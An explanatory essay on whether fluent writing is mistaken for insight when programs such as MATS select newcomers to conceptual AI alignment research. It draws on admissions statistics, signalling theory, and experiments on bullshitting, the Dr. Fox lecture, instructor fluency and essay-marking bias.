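# When good writing is mistaken for insight in judging newcomers to conceptual alignment research

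## What newcomers to conceptual alignment submit, and who judges it

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, safely and reliably. Conceptual alignment research is the part that proceeds by argument, definition and proof sketch, with little or no experiment to check the result. Newcomers, people with no research record in the field, mostly enter it by applying to training programs and posting on a few online forums, where readers judge them largely on their writing. Readers can then give ideas more credit than they deserve because the prose is fluent, the vocabulary is right and the tone is confident. How often that happens depends partly on what newcomers submit and who reads it.

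Much of the public evidence comes from MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a full-time fellowship of ten to twelve weeks in Berkeley and London. Its summer 2026 round had 120 places and 100 mentors, some from Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Claims that no experiment settles

Mentors at MATS run "streams", each with its own research agenda. One of these is in agent foundations, the theory of what it is for a system to reason and act, and its subject is the conditions under which people can justifiably trust an AI system. Suppose a newcomer proposes that people may trust a system once it has passed every test whose answers they can check. A critic will object that a system could pass all of those and still behave badly on questions nobody can check. The newcomer might add that the system must be unable to tell which answers people will check,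 and the critic will ask how anyone could know that. (The exchange is invented.)

Testing a conceptual alignment argument by experiment would require a system advanced enough for the question to matter, plus an independent record of whether that system deserved trust. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this record is missing because nobody can safely put such a system where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers therefore study stand-ins such as honesty. The paper calls work of this sort "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement errs in systematic ways. It is about AI agents doing alignment research, but there are no clear criteria for judging a human applicant's argument either.

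The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people check it. Some work is judged by a number that either improves or does not. In what he calls normal science, which includes mathematics, researchers can check each other's work with experiments or proofs. Conceptual research is the rest, where people judge a claim by thinking and arguing about it, and no later result shows whether they were right. His standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate; in alignment he lists attempts to formalise agency, accounts of new threats and overall safety strategies. The label depends on how others can check the work, whatever kind of thinking produced it, so Carlsmith leaves out relativity, a huge conceptual advance, because physicists could test it.

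In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a commenter replied that the essay overlooks how much normal science also depends on conceptual progress. That seems right, and it blurs the boundary between normal science and conceptual alignment research. It weakens the essay's point about evaluation less, since biologists with a bad concept can usually find data that refute it.

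Some conceptual alignment work becomes testable later. Carlsmith notes that hypotheses about deceptive AI, and about supervising systems stronger than the supervisor, began as theory and that researchers can now run experiments on them. Several of the early papers he lists on supervision date from 2018. Mentors in a program of ten to twelve weeks cannot wait that long, so they have to judge a newcomer's argument when the only way to test it is to have other people think it through.

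Carlsmith thinks that instrument gives some signal, but he points to persistent disagreement in philosophy and politics, and among alignment researchers about which existing work is good. He also grants that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on what counts as a novel argument or a forceful objection, even when they disagree about the answers. Judging applications requires only that narrower kind of agreement, but it is unclear whether alignment, a much younger field, has as much of it as philosophy does.

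The judge hopes to find insight, meaning a claim, distinction or argument that survives objections and is new to the field or newly reached by the author. But the judge sees a text, which also has surface features, such as smoothness, vocabulary, length and tone, that can change while its claims stay the same. For example, two applicants might make the same claim in different words. One writes that passing every test people can run tells them little about how a system behaves where they cannot test it. The other writes that behavioural verification under bounded oversight underdetermines the policy off the verifiable distribution. To many readers, only the second will sound like research.

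### Three kinds of text and their readers

Application answers are short. The general MATS form for summer 2026 took one to two hours, according to *Applying to MATS*. The winter 2027 round required two answers of roughly 200 to 600 words each, a 20-minute reasoning test and, in some tracks (broad areas such as Empirical or Theory), one to three further questions. Applicants who advance then answer questions from particular streams. These answers are usually brief, though some streams require a longer research proposal.

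In that round, Empirical applicants also had to take one or two standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill before choosing streams. Applicants in every other track, including Theory, went straight to stream selection. Some empirical mentors ask for far more. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda asks for about 12 hours of work on a research problem, 20 at most, and a write-up of what the applicant learned. A mentor can check whether the experiments support that write-up. With a theorist, a mentor has mainly the written argument to examine, at least until they arrange an interview or a work test.

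MATS tells prospective applicants that blog posts help to demonstrate research ability, and it recommends getting feedback on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two sites where much of the field publishes informally. Readers there are self-selected. They can vote on a post without finishing it, checking it or giving a reason, and the site adds the votes into a score called karma. LessWrong's *Expertise* topic page shows each post's title, author, date, score, number of comments and estimated reading time before a reader opens it. One post listed there, John Wentworth's *What Money Cannot Buy*, has 330 points, 53 comments and a reading time of four minutes.

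Program write-ups get the most informed reading. MATS fellows traditionally submit a Research Plan midway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. By then the mentor has met the fellow for at least an hour a week, and a research manager has usually met both of them weekly. The mentor therefore knows a good deal about how the fellow arrived at the plan, while other readers may know nothing about it.

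### Two ways of giving too much credit

A judge can credit a text with ideas it does not contain. The applicant who wrote "verifiable distribution" might get a high mark for depth, even though the sentence makes only one familiar observation. A more careful reader, or one with more time, could correct this mistake from the text alone by restating the sentence in plain words.

A judge can also credit an author with ideas that came from a friend, a mentor, an old forum thread or a language model. The argument may be good, but the author would not have reached it independently and perhaps could not defend it. Careful reading does not help much, because the text would be the same if the ideas were the author's own.

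Programs have more reason than journals to worry about the second error. A journal editor wants a good paper, but a fellowship chooses a person from a small sample of work in the hope of better work later, and a borrowed idea is poor evidence that better work will follow. For the same reason, the definition of insight has to include ideas that are new only to their author. A newcomer who independently works out a ten-year-old objection shows much more of the ability that mentors look for than one who copies it.

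Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process behind it. In his example, a police investigator believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent a story like that. If Bob is better at inventing stories than the investigator thinks, the detail proves little. An application reader who takes a subtle paragraph as evidence of a subtle mind makes the same two-part inference, and usually knows very little about the applicant.

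The MATS program has fellows develop their research directions with mentors, and in some streams the mentors assign the direction. The central idea of a strong plan may therefore come from the mentor, and an outside reader, unlike the mentor, has to guess whether it did.

### Why recognising expertise takes expertise

A better judge would correct both errors, but picking one is hard, as the alignment researcher Wentworth explains in the essay with the 330 points. In 1774 an English dairy farmer, Benjamin Jesty, protected his wife and children from smallpox by giving them cowpox. Louis XV died of smallpox the same year. Wentworth argues that a royal bounty would not have saved the king, who could not have told Jesty from the many people selling worthless cures, and whose doctors would probably have warned him against Jesty. Studying the subject does not remove the problem, since bad teachers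 are as hard to spot as bad doctors. Wentworth recommends reading several viewpoints, looking at incentives and, above all, trying the work oneself, but he admits that these shortcuts don't always work.

Conceptual alignment gives judges little that is easy to check and few outcomes to observe. In other fields, checking work is often easier than producing it. Plenty of people can follow a proof they could never have found, and a clinical trial can show that a treatment works before anyone understands why. Wentworth grants that telling which of several supposed experts is right is often easier than working everything out from scratch. But even where conceptual alignment work includes a proof, the dispute tends to be over whether its definitions capture anything that matters. According to the description of the MATS agent-foundations stream, an applicant with deep mathematics and no philosophy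 might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful, and the same presumably holds for judges.

MATS deals with this by having mentors judge the newcomers. According to *MATS mentor selection*, it chooses the mentors based on expert opinions of various research directions, collected from several perspectives within the field. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for 223 fellows, and MATS expected to accept only 80. Delegating to mentors looks like a reasonable answer to Wentworth's problem, but it means that experts vouch for mentors and mentors vouch for newcomers, with no outside test. If these people shared a weakness for a certain style of writing, the process would be unlikely to reveal it.

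### The summer 2026 round at MATS

MATS has become much harder to get into. In a LessWrong discussion, *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a participant writing on the program's behalf put the acceptance rate at 33% in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. MATS has also centralized its application review. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that each stream read its own applicants for two earlier cohorts, that the next cohort added some central review, and that summer 2026, the tenth cohort, was the first with fully central review.

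That page belongs to an unsigned analysis of admissions data, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), dated 10 May 2026, which is also the source of the following counts. After the removal of duplicates, *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives 2,203 applicants. They went through three stages:

1. A language model screened each applicant's background, experience and stated motivation. It passed 1,991 people, about 90%.
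2. A language model scored the remaining applicants' materials against rubrics. This was the harshest cut in absolute numbers, and 804 people got through.
3. Mentors reviewed the applicants to their own streams. They took 519 people further, for example to a work test or interview, and ranked 189. MATS made 126 offers and put the other 63 on a waitlist.

1,399 people, or 64%, dropped out before the mentor stage. Of the 687 applicants who ticked the Theory track, 229 reached the mentor stage, 75 were ranked and 36 received offers.

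*Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the formula for second-stage scores in the Empirical track. Research skills count for 50% of the score, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. Technical execution is half machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics, so mathematics makes up 7% of the total. The formula has no separate term for the quality of an argument. An applicant's research skills score is reduced by up to 40% when their experience is far from the relevant streams. The analysis gives no such formula for the Theory track.

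The language model also recommended advancing or rejecting each applicant for each stream, and mentors could see these recommendations. *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports 9,143 such pairings of applicant and stream across 46 streams. The model recommended advancing in 8,340 of them, and mentors ranked the applicant in 3.0% of those cases. Of the 803 it recommended rejecting, mentors ranked six. The analysis counts the model as a good screen because it caught 97.7% of the people whom mentors eventually ranked, but a screen that approves 91% of pairings would catch most of them anyway. Mentors may also have followed some of the recommendations to reject. Either way, mentors had to make the finer distinctions between applicants themselves.

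MATS does not publish how long a mentor spends on an application. Streams average about 200 pairings each, which would take 33 hours to read at ten minutes per pairing, so a typical first reading probably lasts minutes. Streams with several mentors can split the reading.

### How far to trust the admissions data

The analysis needs to be read with care. It has no named author and is on a separate site from MATS's own. Notes about "project memory", "contract tests" and a CLAUDE.md file (a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant) suggest that a language model did at least part of the work. The analysis also contains mistakes. It describes the program as having "just started" on 10 May, but MATS gives June as the start. On the page *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the commentary describes the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree as growing, but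 the table beside it shows a fall from 44% to 35%. The same table accounts for only three quarters of the 2026 applicants. One page puts 804 people at the mentor stage, and another uses a sample of 1,059.

The broad figures do agree with what MATS publishes. An offer rate of 126 in 2,203 is 5.7%, within the official range of 4–7%, and the number of offers fits a cohort of 120. MATS's pages on the program and on applying do not give stage-by-stage counts, so outsiders cannot check those. The aggregate numbers seem good enough to describe the process in outline, but the written interpretations deserve less trust than the tables.

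The evidence about theorists is even more indirect. Most of the detailed results concern the Empirical track, which 1,683 of the applicants selected. Applicants could select several tracks, so some of the 36 offers under Theory may have gone to people whom empirical streams wanted. "Theory" also covers both conceptual research and mathematical work on neural networks. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that a detector flagged at least one answer from 37% of the applicants it covered, but the paper lists no questions specific to Theory. The analysis also measures quality only through proxies such as publications and mentors' ratings, and those ratings mostly reflect one overall impression of the fellow.

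## When good writing is evidence of good thinking

Mentors can reasonably judge newcomers partly by their prose. Good writing and good thinking seem to go together, and a reader with only a few minutes and no experimental results to check has few better clues. How strong this evidence is depends on why the two go together and on how many applicants have anything new to say.

### Fixing the sentence and fixing the idea

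The essayist and startup investor Paul Graham (2025) argues in *Good Writing* that writing is more likely to be right if it sounds good. By "right" he means that it is true, draws the conclusions that matter most, and explores each in the right amount of detail.

Graham's evidence is his own experience. When he laid out his first book, a section would sometimes run one line over the page, and he would rewrite it to be a line shorter. He always preferred the new version, even though the constraint had nothing to do with the ideas. He compares this to shaking a bin of objects. The shakes are arbitrary, but gravity keeps the objects from packing more loosely, so they settle closer together. Similarly, a writer who has to rewrite a passage won't make it less true. Graham adds that writers are their own first readers. He rereads some passages 50 or 100 times, looking for anything that seems wrong,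 and mistakes are easier to notice in text that flows.

For example, an applicant might write, "Oversight fails because the model is deceptive and oversight cannot detect deception." The sentence sounds circular. To fix it, the applicant has to decide whether the model is hiding its aims or whether the overseers know too little to spot bad work even when the model hides nothing. These problems have different remedies, and the applicant may not have separated them before noticing that the sentence sounded wrong.

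Graham limits his claim that good writing is more likely to be right to writing that develops ideas. A write-up of a good experiment can be badly written, because the ideas are often more in the work than in the writing. The claim therefore suits conceptual alignment research better than most fields, since researchers there usually work out the argument on the page. Graham also excludes textbooks and popular surveys, which describe other people's ideas, and a newcomer's summary of a known debate seems to belong with them.

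Graham concedes that a smooth liar can write something beautiful and false by reasoning well from a false premise. For example, if the number of jobs in a country were fixed, immigrants really would be taking other people's jobs. Good prose is therefore evidence of consistency rather than truth, though Graham thinks the two converge when the writer is honest. That is doubtful in alignment research, where an argument may start from a premise about how some future system would behave, and honesty does not help an author check that premise.

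Graham's argument is also hard to apply to judging because he compares drafts by one author, whose tenth draft is plausibly better reasoned than the first. A judge compares final drafts by different authors without knowing how many drafts came before, and a natural stylist's first draft may sound better than a careful thinker's tenth.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives writing an even larger role in *Learning By Writing*. He reads one to three prominent pieces on each side of a question, then writes down a view and defends it, long before he feels qualified to have one. He lists the weaknesses of his case, reads about whichever point is most likely to change his mind, and revises or switches sides. He repeats this many times before he asks other people for criticism. In his main example, he first claimed that life has steadily improved throughout history,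 then that hunter-gatherers had got important things right and that agriculture destroyed them. He now thinks both claims are wrong. After reading, he constantly feels that he knows what he thinks, but finds when he starts to write that he doesn't.

This is a good reason to ask applicants for a written argument but a weaker reason to reward smooth prose, because nothing in Karnofsky's process depends on how the sentences sound. Signs of that process would include a claim narrow enough to defend and an answer to the objection a critic would raise first. A judge has to read for content to find those, and an answer of a few hundred words has little room for them. Both essays also describe the experience of people who write well and for whom writing has worked. Someone who thinks best at a whiteboard would be less likely to publish an essay about it.

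### Explaining things that do not exist

In *Bullshit Ability as an Honest Signal of Intelligence* (2021), the psychologist Martin Turpin and his colleagues tested the link between convincing prose and ability using "bullshit", a technical term for communication meant to impress, without concern for truth. They recruited 483 undergraduates for one study and 534 for another, according to *Bullshitting as a signal of intelligence* (2021), a post on an economics blog.

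*New psychology research indicates that bullshitting is sign of intelligence* (Dolan, 2021) describes a study in which participants rated how well they knew ten concepts, four of which the researchers had made up, including "subjunctive scaling" and "neural acceptance". The researchers then asked some participants to write the most convincing explanation they could of each term, inventing one if necessary and not worrying about truth. Other participants rated how accurate and satisfying the explanations were. The writers also took vocabulary and abstract reasoning tests.

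People who wrote more convincing nonsense scored higher on both tests, though Turpin's team called the association modest. In the second study, raters also thought the more convincing writers were more intelligent.

Janičík and Čavojová (2025), in *A Better Bullshitter Does Not Have to Be a Bigger Bullshitter*, used the same writing task with 390 Slovak adults and a different test of verbal ability. Six psychology students rated each participant's explanations, and the researchers kept each person's best one. The scores for these explanations correlated with verbal ability at 0.35, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so verbal ability accounted for about 12% of the variation in those scores. If both scores follow a bell curve, someone in the better half at inventing explanations has about a 61% chance of being in the better half on verbal ability, compared with 50% if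 the two were unrelated.

The raters' impressions of the writers' intelligence had a correlation of 0.87 with how convincing they found the nonsense, but only 0.31 with the writers' measured verbal ability. Janičík and Čavojová acknowledge that the 0.87 is partly an artefact, because the same people gave both ratings. Even so, the raters seem to have thought they were learning much more about the writers than they were.

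The explanations contained no insight, since there was nothing to have insight into, so a convincing one was mild evidence of a capable author but no evidence of a good idea. Evidence of a capable author is of some use in choosing fellows, although a vocabulary test is very different from a test of alignment research.

*Bullshit and Intelligence* (2021), an unsigned commentary, questions the evolutionary explanation that Turpin's team give for their results and argues that general intelligence explains the whole pattern. If so, polished prose is mostly evidence of the same ability that a reasoning test measures, and mentors who can see scores from the MATS reasoning test should probably give prose less weight than mentors who can't.

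Turpin's team also found that people with higher test scores were less willing to claim knowledge of the fake concepts. Everyone in the experiment's writing group had to bluff, but applicants can choose whether to. If able applicants mostly decline, convincing but empty writing in a real application is weaker evidence of its author's ability than it was in the experiment. The Slovak data do not confirm that able people are less willing to bluff, since willingness to claim knowledge was almost unrelated to verbal ability there (−0.06).

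### Why the cost of a signal matters

A signal is something a judge can see that is more common among people who have the quality sought than among people who lack it. The economist Michael Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when people's own choices will produce that difference. His employer learns how productive workers are only after hiring them. Before that, the employer can see how much education they chose to get, which costs them money, time and effort. Spence mentions admissions procedures as another setting that the model fits. His example goes as follows:

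1. Some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group one half. Education does nothing to make anyone more productive.
2. The employer believes that anyone with at least a certain amount of education, *y\**, is worth 2 and that everyone else is worth 1, and pays them accordingly.
3. Workers therefore get either no education or exactly *y\**, because any other amount costs more without raising their pay.
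4. A less productive worker ends up with 1 by skipping education and 2 − *y\** by getting it. Skipping is better if *y\** is above 1.
5. A more productive worker ends up with 1 by skipping education and 2 − *y\**/2 by getting it. Getting it is better if *y\** is below 2.

Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. At 1.5, for example, education would leave the less productive with 0.5 instead of 1, and the more productive with 1.25. The employer then finds that the new hires are as productive as it expected from their education, and keeps the rule.

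If education costs both groups the same, everyone makes the same choice about it, so the employer learns nothing from it. People may still have to get it. Suppose that each unit costs everyone 1, that half the workers are worth 2 and half are worth 1, and that the employer pays the average, 1.5, to anyone with 0.4 units and pays 1 to the rest. Everyone then gets the 0.4 units, because they end up with 1.1 instead of 1. The requirement persists even though it doesn't separate the two groups, and this is one way that polished prose could become compulsory in applications without being informative.

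Polish is a signal of insight, then, only if it is easier for people who have insight. It could be, because writing clearly about something may be easier once one has understood it, as Graham's argument would suggest, and because the same general ability may help with both writing and research. But polish is easiest for people who are good at polishing, who may not have insight. Spence notes that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because it may be easier to acquire for people with one ability but not for people with another.

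The employer Spence describes soon finds out what new workers can do, so mistaken beliefs about education do not last. Judges of conceptual arguments seldom get that kind of correction, and a program does not see how the people it rejected for clumsy prose would have done. Spence describes a similar trap, in which an employer's beliefs drive some workers into another market, so the employer never gets the experience that would correct those beliefs.

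Unlike Spence's employer, mentors can read the argument as well as notice how it sounds. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) extends Spence's model to employers who, like mentors, have direct but imperfect information about applicants.

### How far polish should move a judge

Spence's model explains why polish might be more common among people with insights. A judge can calculate how much to conclude from it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 newcomers apply and 10% of them have an insight. Polished prose appears in 70% of the applications with an insight and in 20% of the rest.

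| | Polished | Unpolished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real idea | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| No real idea | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Of the 250 polished applications, 70 contain a real idea, which is 28%. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common polish is among applications with a real idea than among those without one. Here it is 70% divided by 20%, or 3.5. Multiplying the initial odds of a real idea, 1 to 9, by 3.5 gives odds of 3.5 to 9, which is again a probability of 28%.

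A judge who ignored polish would lose useful information. Picking 100 applicants at random from the whole pool would yield about ten real ideas, while picking 100 from the polished pile would yield about 28. But 180 of the 250 polished applications, or 72%, contain no real idea, so a judge who assumed that every polished application was insightful would be wrong nearly three times out of four.

Graham thinks it is usually safe to conclude that the ideas in clumsy writing are wrong. This holds in the invented pool, where 96% of the unpolished applications have no real idea. But before reading any applications, the judge could already expect 90% of them to have none, so the clumsiness adds little evidence. The unpolished applications also contain 30 of the pool's 100 real ideas.

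The share of applicants who have a real idea matters as much as the likelihood ratio. If that share were 30%, the same polish would raise the chance that an applicant has one to 60%, and if it were 2%, to about 7%. Readers can therefore trust good prose more in a pool already screened for quality, unless the screen rewarded polish. If the language model that screens applications at MATS scores smooth writing higher, mentors who also favour it count the same evidence twice.

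Judges can make a similar mistake within one text by counting a confident tone and the right vocabulary as additional clues. A second clue would raise the chance from 28% to about 58% if it were as strong as the first and independent of it. But people tend to pick up that tone and vocabulary along with smooth sentences, by reading and imitating the same forum posts, so all three together are little more evidence than one.

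### What weakens the signal

Anything that makes it easier for people without ideas to write polished applications lowers the likelihood ratio. If friends who know the program edit everyone's drafts, for example, polish might appear in 90% of the applications with a real idea and 40% of the others (invented numbers again). The ratio falls to 2.25, and the chance of a real idea behind a polished application falls from 28% to 20%. AI that can write the prose would raise both percentages further. A coach who keeps asking what a sentence means may also improve the idea, but then the coach deserves some of the credit.

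Time to revise may have a similar effect, judging by an experiment on lying. In *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* (2023), Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues had 400 Polish participants argue for and against their real views on topics such as compulsory vaccination, once aloud without preparation and once in writing. Raters then judged which statements were sincere, using transcripts of the spoken ones. Participants who did better on a reasoning test told more credible lies aloud, though the test explained only about 3% of the variation. In writing the link was not statistically significant, and the researchers think this is because participants had time to edit. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the estimated effects were 0.05 for speech and 0.03 for writing, each with a standard error of 0.02, and may not differ.

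First language also matters because it affects how hard it is to write polished prose, but not how good the writer's ideas are. Suppose that half of the 1,000 applicants are native English speakers and that real ideas are equally common in both halves. Among native speakers, 90% of applications with a real idea are polished, as are 30% of those without one. For the others, the figures are 50% and 10%. These invented rates average out to the same table as before, but a polished application now has a 25% chance of containing a real idea if it comes from a native speaker and a 36% chance if it comes from anyone else. Of the 30 unpolished applications with real ideas, 25 come from people writing in a second language. A judge who applies one standard of prose to everyone will overlook half of the second-language applicants with real ideas, but only a tenth of the native speakers with them.

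Applicants trained in essay writing but not in research raise a problem Spence noted, that a signal can reflect one ability and not another. A former debater or literature graduate may write a polished page about almost anything. If such people write polished pages 95% of the time when they have a real idea and 90% of the time when they don't, a polished page raises the chance that they have one from 10% to about 10.5%. The same page would be better evidence from a mathematician who has rarely written an essay. Judges who know an applicant's background can allow for this by asking how often people with that training write this well without a real idea.

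## How smooth prose and a confident tone raise the marks given to ideas

Experiments on lectures, essays and courtroom testimony suggest that a polished style makes the ideas themselves look better. A judge who counts polish as one clue among several can in principle weigh it correctly, but this effect is harder to see. A mentor could therefore count good writing twice, first by giving an argument a high mark for rigour because it reads well, and then by adding credit for the writing.

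### From an easy read to a high mark

Psychologists call the ease with which someone takes in information processing fluency. Suppose that two applicants make the same claim about testing AI systems, one in three smooth sentences and the other in a knotted paragraph that the mentor has to read twice. The smooth version could earn a higher mark for its ideas as follows:

1. The mentor follows the smooth version with little effort.
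2. Because it took so little effort, the claim feels familiar, and a familiar claim is easy to mistake for a true one.
3. The mentor puts the feeling down to the argument, although the sentences produced it.
4. The good impression raises the marks for separate qualities, such as originality. This is the halo effect.

According to *Instructor Fluency Correlates with Students' Ratings of Their Learning and Their Instructor*, audiences often take it as a sign of quality when a presentation is easy to follow, and may rate it above a harder one with the same content.

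Suppose the mentor marks originality, rigour and clarity out of 5. The knotted version gets 3 for each, a total of 9. The smooth version deserves 5 for clarity and 3 for each of the others, a total of 11. If the halo effect also raises its marks for originality and rigour to 4, the total is 13, and half of its four-point lead is undeserved. Anyone who later reads the marks will see that applicant ahead on all three criteria, though the two versions differ only in clarity.

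We cannot tell from ordinary ratings how often style raises the marks given to ideas, because real abilities also tend to go together. MATS fellows whom mentors mark highly on one measure mostly get high marks on the others, which could be a halo effect or could mean that some fellows are good at everything. Experimenters avoid this problem by keeping the content the same and changing the style.

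### The Dr. Fox lecture

According to Knight's *The Dr. Fox Effect*, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly tested in 1973 whether a sufficiently impressive lecture could leave experienced learners satisfied that they had learned something, even if its content was meaningless. They hired a distinguished-looking actor, called him Dr. Fox and gave him an impressive fake biography. He lectured on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about.

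According to Armstrong (1980), the hour-long talk consisted of contradictions, false logic, irrelevant jokes and references to unrelated topics, and was followed by 30 minutes of discussion. The 55 people who heard it, over three sessions, were all highly educated social workers, psychologists, psychiatrists, educators or administrators. They described it on a questionnaire as clear and stimulating, and nobody realised it was nonsense.

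The study has two serious weaknesses. Every audience got the same empty talk, so we can't tell whether the delivery, the biography or ordinary politeness caused the good ratings. And people can call a talk clear and stimulating without thinking they learned anything from it.

Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, repeated the experiment with the original video and also asked students how much they had learned. Every sample again rated the lecture favourably, but the students did not believe they had learned from it, although they enjoyed it. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, lists this study as the only replication and records the outcome as mixed. People seem able to separate enjoyment from learning when asked about learning. A mentor who gives a single overall mark has less reason to separate them.

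A controlled follow-up, whose abstract appears in Discover's *NCBI ROFL*, is more worrying for anyone who ranks applicants. The researchers varied how much content a lecture covered and how seductive its delivery was, then had 207 students rate the lecture and take a 26-item test. Students who saw the seductive versions gave higher ratings but also did better on the test, so the higher ratings were partly deserved. However, the ratings distinguished lectures with more content from those with less only when the delivery was dull.

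The ratings here stopped tracking substance once the style was good enough. If prose worked the same way, polish would raise marks and also hide differences in substance between well-written applications, so a mentor might rank them with little regard to the quality of their ideas.

### Fluent lecturers

In another experiment from 2013, the psychologist Shana Carpenter and three colleagues showed students a video of an instructor explaining a scientific concept. Some students saw a fluent presentation and others a halting one. Those who saw the fluent instructor expected to remember more, but they did not learn more. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues report the same pattern in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. In an actual course, students who rated their instructors as more fluent also tended to think they had learned more, although this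 correlation does not show whether fluent instructors also teach better.

In this research, "fluent" refers to a confident manner as well as ease. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors*, filmed two versions of a 22-minute lecture by the same instructor, who was strong, confident and deliberate in one and uncertain, hesitant and disengaged in the other. Such comparisons cannot separate the effect of easy material from the effect of a confident manner, and neither the confident nor the hesitant manner has an exact equivalent in prose.

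Laboratory results on fluency may also fail to carry over to everyday settings. Improve with Metacognition's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* argues that there is little reason to expect artificial changes in how easy material is to perceive to harm how students study outside the laboratory. It suggests that researchers look at more realistic variation, such as that in Carpenter's work on instructors.

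Although the students in these experiments judged their own learning and a mentor judges someone else's thinking, the mistakes are related. A mentor who enjoys the feeling of having understood a smooth answer may overestimate how much substance it had.

### The same essay with and without mistakes

Research on essay marking comes closest to a mentor reading applications, because the judges read text and give it a mark that matters to the writer. *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Steve Graham, Karen Harris and Michael Hebert, 2011) pooled 17 papers on the subject. In the typical experiment, researchers made two versions of a student's paper with the same content, for example one with spelling mistakes and one without. Teachers, trainee teachers, graduate students or college instructors then marked them.

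The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely marks are spread. The last column shows where a middle-ranked paper would end up if marks followed a bell curve.

| Change to the paper | Experiments | Average effect | New percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor handwriting, school students | 5 | −1.03 | 15th |
| Poor handwriting, college students | 4 | −0.39 | 35th |
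| Grammar mistakes | 5 | −0.56 | 29th |
| Spelling mistakes | 5 | −0.38 | 35th |
| Typed instead of handwritten | 7 | −0.48 | 32nd |

Marking down bad spelling is fair when grading writing, but in four of the five spelling experiments the markers were supposed to judge the content. In one, from 1966, 66 trainee teachers marked an essay 0.59 standard deviations lower when 3% of its words were misspelled. In another, from 1967, 150 teachers gave marks 0.50 standard deviations lower when 5% were misspelled. Three of the five grammar experiments also asked for content marks, and those marks fell by 0.48 to 1.00 standard deviations. These results are about as close as the experiments come to showing the halo effect directly, because the ideas were identical and the marks for them changed.

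The evidence is weaker for older writers, who are more like applicants. In the only spelling experiment on college essays, misspelling 13% of the words made almost no difference to the content mark (+0.03). In the only grammar experiment on college essays, 12 trained instructors marked the version with weaker grammar 0.24 lower. Graham and colleagues are not sure why mistakes lower the marks of college writing less, and one experiment on each kind of mistake is little evidence for any explanation.

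Even a penalty of 0.24 standard deviations for grammar mistakes would matter in a competitive round, and the more selective the program, the larger the share of deserving applicants it would exclude. Suppose a program advances applicants above a mark that 10% of clean answers reach. If grammar mistakes lowered every mark by 0.24 standard deviations, only 6.4% of the same answers would get through, so about a third of the people who deserved to advance would miss out. At a cutoff that half of the clean answers reach, the share would fall from 50% to about 41%, a loss of less than a fifth.

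Typed papers also lost marks, so neat presentation doesn't always help. One explanation, from a study that Graham and colleagues describe but could not obtain, is that markers judge a typed paper as a finished product but give a handwritten one the benefit of the doubt. If so, how polished a paper seems depends on what readers expect. The effect of presentation also varies between markers. In one experiment, legibility influenced markers whose own handwriting was neat but not those whose handwriting was messy. By analogy, good prose might most influence mentors who pride themselves on their own prose, although the markers in that experiment weren't judging prose style.

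Training can help if it is about the bias itself. Ordinary training in using a marking scheme did not remove the effects in any of the pooled studies. But Russell and Tao (2004), in *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores*, gave markers an additional session in which they read about the earlier research, practised on papers in different formats, and learned to keep a mental count of errors and to consider what was influencing them before giving a mark. Afterwards the gap between typed and handwritten papers was −0.03, which is close to zero. This is encouraging, because a program could run such a session in an afternoon. However, smoothness is harder to count than spelling mistakes, and a marker who notices it still has to guess how much it affected the mark.

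Graham and colleagues also report that a researcher in 1929 thought a marker faced with a messy paper might stop partway and give it a low grade, glance at it and give whatever grade the student seemed to deserve, or read it all and think less of it. A mentor with a couple of hundred applications could easily do either of the first two, and then the argument would hardly affect the mark.

### Confidence before and after an error comes to light

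Anderson, Brion, Moore and Kennedy found in 2012 that highly confident people gained higher status whether or not their ability matched their confidence. According to *When overconfidence is revealed to others*, a later paper on the same theory, those findings came from settings where other people were unlikely to discover anyone's actual ability. Most first readings of an application are also unlikely to reveal the applicant's actual ability.

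Confident people can lose their advantage in credibility when an error comes to light. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, ran two experiments with college students on how people judge witnesses. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes one with two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one not. The students first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

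The students cared about calibration, meaning whether a person's confidence matches what the person knows. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had participants choose between two opposing witnesses and found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed. The researchers suggest that people treat confidence as a sign of being right only until they have some evidence about calibration. A mentor reading 300 words by a stranger usually has no such evidence.

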